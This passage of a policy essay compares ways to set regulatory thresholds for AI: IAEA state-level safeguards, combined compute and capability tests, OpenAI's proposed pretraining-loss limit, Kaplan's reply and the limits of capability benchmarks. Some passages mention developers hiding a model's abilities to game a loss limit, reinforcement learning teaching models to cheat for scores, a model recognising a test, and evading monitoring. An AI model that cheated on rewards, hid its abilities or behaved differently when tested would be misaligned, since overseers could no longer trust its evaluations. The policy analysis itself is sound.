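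The Agency then plans inspections for the state as a whole, based on six factors: the type of agreement and the conclusion drawn under it, the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities, the competence of its accounting authority, the measures inspectors can use there, the state's cooperation, and the Agency's past experience in the country. Balanced accounts at every plant are no longer enough to show that the state is meeting its obligation.

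From 2012 Russia led a group of governments that objected to this approach. Cooperation is partly a matter of opinion, and some of the information the Agency uses comes from the intelligence services of other countries. In 2014 the Agency assured its members that the approach created no new rights or obligations, and that it would critically assess information from all sources.

The Agency's record partly supports the objectors. In 1992 the Board reported Romania to the UN Security Council over about 100 milligrams of plutonium that the country's new government had disclosed. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium and enriched a little uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern, praised South Korea's cooperation and made no finding of non-compliance. All these amounts were far too small for a weapon, and both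 governments had cooperated, so the facts alone do not easily explain the different outcomes.

A numerical rule would have treated the two countries alike, but a threshold of one significant quantity (SQ) would have missed both. The state-level approach can find dangers that don't appear in any plant's accounts, but it requires governments to trust the Agency's analysts and the politicians on its Board. Publishing the six factors helps a state predict how often inspectors will come, but helps less in predicting how the Board will react to what they find.

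### Requiring more than one measure

A drafter who wants less discretion can combine several numerical thresholds. The effect depends on whether a model must meet all of them or only one.

Suppose there are 10 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. A compute threshold catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. A capability test catches 70 per cent and 10 per cent. If the two make errors independently, the results are:

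| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| Capability test alone | 7 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Both | 5.6 on average | 1.8 on average |
| Either | 9.4 on average | 25.2 on average |

Requiring both protects harmless models and misses more dangerous ones, while accepting either does the opposite.

Existing laws mostly add tests that a developer must also meet, such as California's revenue test. Anthropic's proposed framework would accept research spending in place of revenue, which would cover a well-funded start-up that hasn't sold anything yet. But neither revenue nor research spending measures danger, so these combined tests mainly identify developers that can afford to comply.

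A rule could also limit an activity across the whole company. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for rules that would restrict all the compute a company spends on making AI more capable. Such a rule would still apply to a developer that replaced one large training run with many small ones. The simplest version would count everything an AI company does, but Westover and Sheffield exclude some work, such as narrow safety research, so that companies can still use their remaining chips for it. They would rather count some harmless work than let a company relabel its capabilities research. Auditors would have to apply the definition to thousands of jobs, so how predictable the rule was would depend on whether they agreed with one another.

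In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for duties based on capability. The request, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, included common tests, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release. Two months later, the company's chief scientist proposed a different kind of number for pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development.

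### OpenAI's proposal: a limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, starts from the view that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor of text. The quality of that predictor is therefore the thing to track. Pretraining loss measures it as follows:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to what actually came next)

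A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is another way to express the same measurement. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed set of its own computer code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of code rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

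Companies would cross each common limit only after a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The duty is therefore about oversight, and the number determines when a company must show it has met that duty.

Loss has several advantages for this purpose. It summarises many abilities in one figure and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as an exam score does. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may introduce new risks.

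Choosing the value is difficult. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best internal model was already at 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. At the faster rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in:

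(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 = 0.21 years, or two and a half months

It would reach 0.68 in four months. At the older rate, the same steps would take about one and a half years and two and a half years. Negotiators who relied on the trend up to 2025 would have thought they had plenty of time.

Pachocki acknowledged four problems: companies' figures are hard to compare, loss is not tied to the tests people can act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The figures are hard to compare because each company uses its own data and may divide text into different units. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which may distort the company's own curve.

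### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's losses in return, and argued that loss is a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He objected first that loss does not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of his charts. The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

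| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had been improving by about 14 points a year, so the gap is more than a year and a half of progress. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. On that view, a loss limit is a good way to choose models to examine but a poor basis for exempting the rest.

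The newer Claude models weaken this objection somewhat. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven of them, four released and three internal:

| Claude model, 2026 | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
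| Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These make 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher score, so loss ranked one company's recent models very well. This pattern may not last, because a company under a loss limit would have a new reason to look for gains that don't come from lowering loss. Pachocki had also proposed using loss alongside other measurements, so the GPT-4.5 example is decisive only against a limit based on loss alone.

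Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. It could do this by changing how training winds down, adding other training objectives or using a format that does not match the test data. The developer would lose almost no business, because customers don't choose a product for its low loss. But to look weaker on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

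Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never wrote the letter Z could be very capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it would give a probability of zero to something that does occur. An auditor would notice that. A subtler version is easy to construct. If one piece of text in 1,000 is of a kind to which the model gives a probability of one in a billion, the average loss rises by about:

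−ln(10^−9) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.02

That would hide more than six weeks of OpenAI's recent progress. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company adopts a new training objective for good reasons.

The third objection was that a limit on pretraining could make models more dangerous. Companies would take smaller pretrained models and apply more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or cheat. As evidence Kaplan gave misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that had gone through the same later training. A lower score is better:

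| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour. The audit compared different pretrained models after similar reinforcement learning, so it did not test the effect of applying more reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model, which is what a limit would lead companies to do.

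Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining has its own danger. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so overseers who read that reasoning learn less. Kaplan expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too. Part of the disagreement is over which kind of training is harder to supervise, and neither company has published evidence that settles it.

Larsen and colleagues also describe a problem they call overhang, in which researchers keep finding better methods that their companies are not allowed to use. Capabilities could jump if the limit ended or somebody broke it, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at once. Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways to slow development, but they still think a loss limit would be worth having if an independent body supervised it. The proposal did not name such a body.

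Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access to unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Kaplan's proposal covers more of the danger than one number would, but it gives companies more results to dispute. Somebody would still have to decide what happens when one measure passes its limit and another does not.

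### The weaknesses of capability tests

Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute or loss does, but they become less useful as models improve. Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a broad exam published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 86.4 and, in 2025, GPT-4.1 90.2. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so scores stop rising at about 93. No model would reach a threshold of 95 per cent without cheating, while almost every new model would soon reach one of 90.

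Harder tests only postpone the problem. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what its tests could measure. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

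*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so an index can keep the same scale when new tests replace exhausted ones. But the result depends on who does the calculation. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90 per cent range of 145.34 to 148.51, while Anthropic's version gives 149. A threshold of 148 would cover o3 under Anthropic's version but not under Epoch AI's. A law would have to specify the tests, the settings and the body that publishes the score.

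A general index also does not measure any particular danger. Developers do that with trials such as the one the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which novices simulate steps in a biological attack with or without an AI model. Such trials are often too small to settle a close case. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 14 of 50 with it. If the model made no difference, the group using it would still lead by at least that much about one time in five by chance.

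Testers must also draw out a model's full ability, which is difficult if the developer gains from a low score or the model recognises the test.

### Choosing a design for three duties

Consider three invented models:

| Model | Training compute | Developer | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^25 | Start-up | Low; well behind the frontier |
| B | 6 × 10^25 | Large company | High |
| C | 5 × 10^24 | Small company | High; the developer copied a stronger model's abilities and added intensive reinforcement learning |

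For a reporting duty, California's threshold of 10^26 would miss all three models. A threshold of 10^25 would catch A and B, though the report on A would be unnecessary. To catch C, the law should also require a report when a model reaches a set score on a capability index, and let officials designate models that meet neither test. A right of rebuttal would add little, because proving that A is harmless would probably take more work than reporting on it. There is also little reason for a revenue exemption if the report is short.

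Under a licensing duty, a developer needs permission before release, so misjudging A could ruin its developer. Officials should use compute or the capability score only to determine who has to apply, then decide each application on the basis of tests for specific dangers. A's developer should have a quick way to show that its model is far behind the frontier. The authority would also need to judge the developer as a whole, including its security and its ability to monitor its models, much as the IAEA judges a state. Because rivals will suspect favouritism, the authority should publish the factors it considers and the reasons for its decisions, and allow appeals.

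Reviewing each model takes staff. Kumar and Manning forecast 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028. If each review occupied four people for three months, the authority would need 48 full-time reviewers that year, plus more for any models like C.

Suppose governments want to ban anyone from building models as dangerous as B and C. They cannot rely on capability tests, because the tests are possible only after the developer has built the model. They need a number that inspectors can check before or during training, which makes compute the main candidate. A limit of 10^25 would stop B but permit C. A limit of 10^24 would stop both, but the extra margin would also forbid A. If auditors were present to measure loss, it could serve as a second threshold, halting a run when a model learns faster than expected.

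The ban should also follow the Chemical Weapons Convention in stating the prohibition in words, so that a developer who knowingly builds a model like C with 9 × 10^23 operations still breaks the law. Officials can reasonably designate a model after the fact when the developer then has to file a report. If they could do so under a ban, a developer might be punished for a training run that nobody could have known was forbidden, which is why the prohibition needs the word "knowingly".
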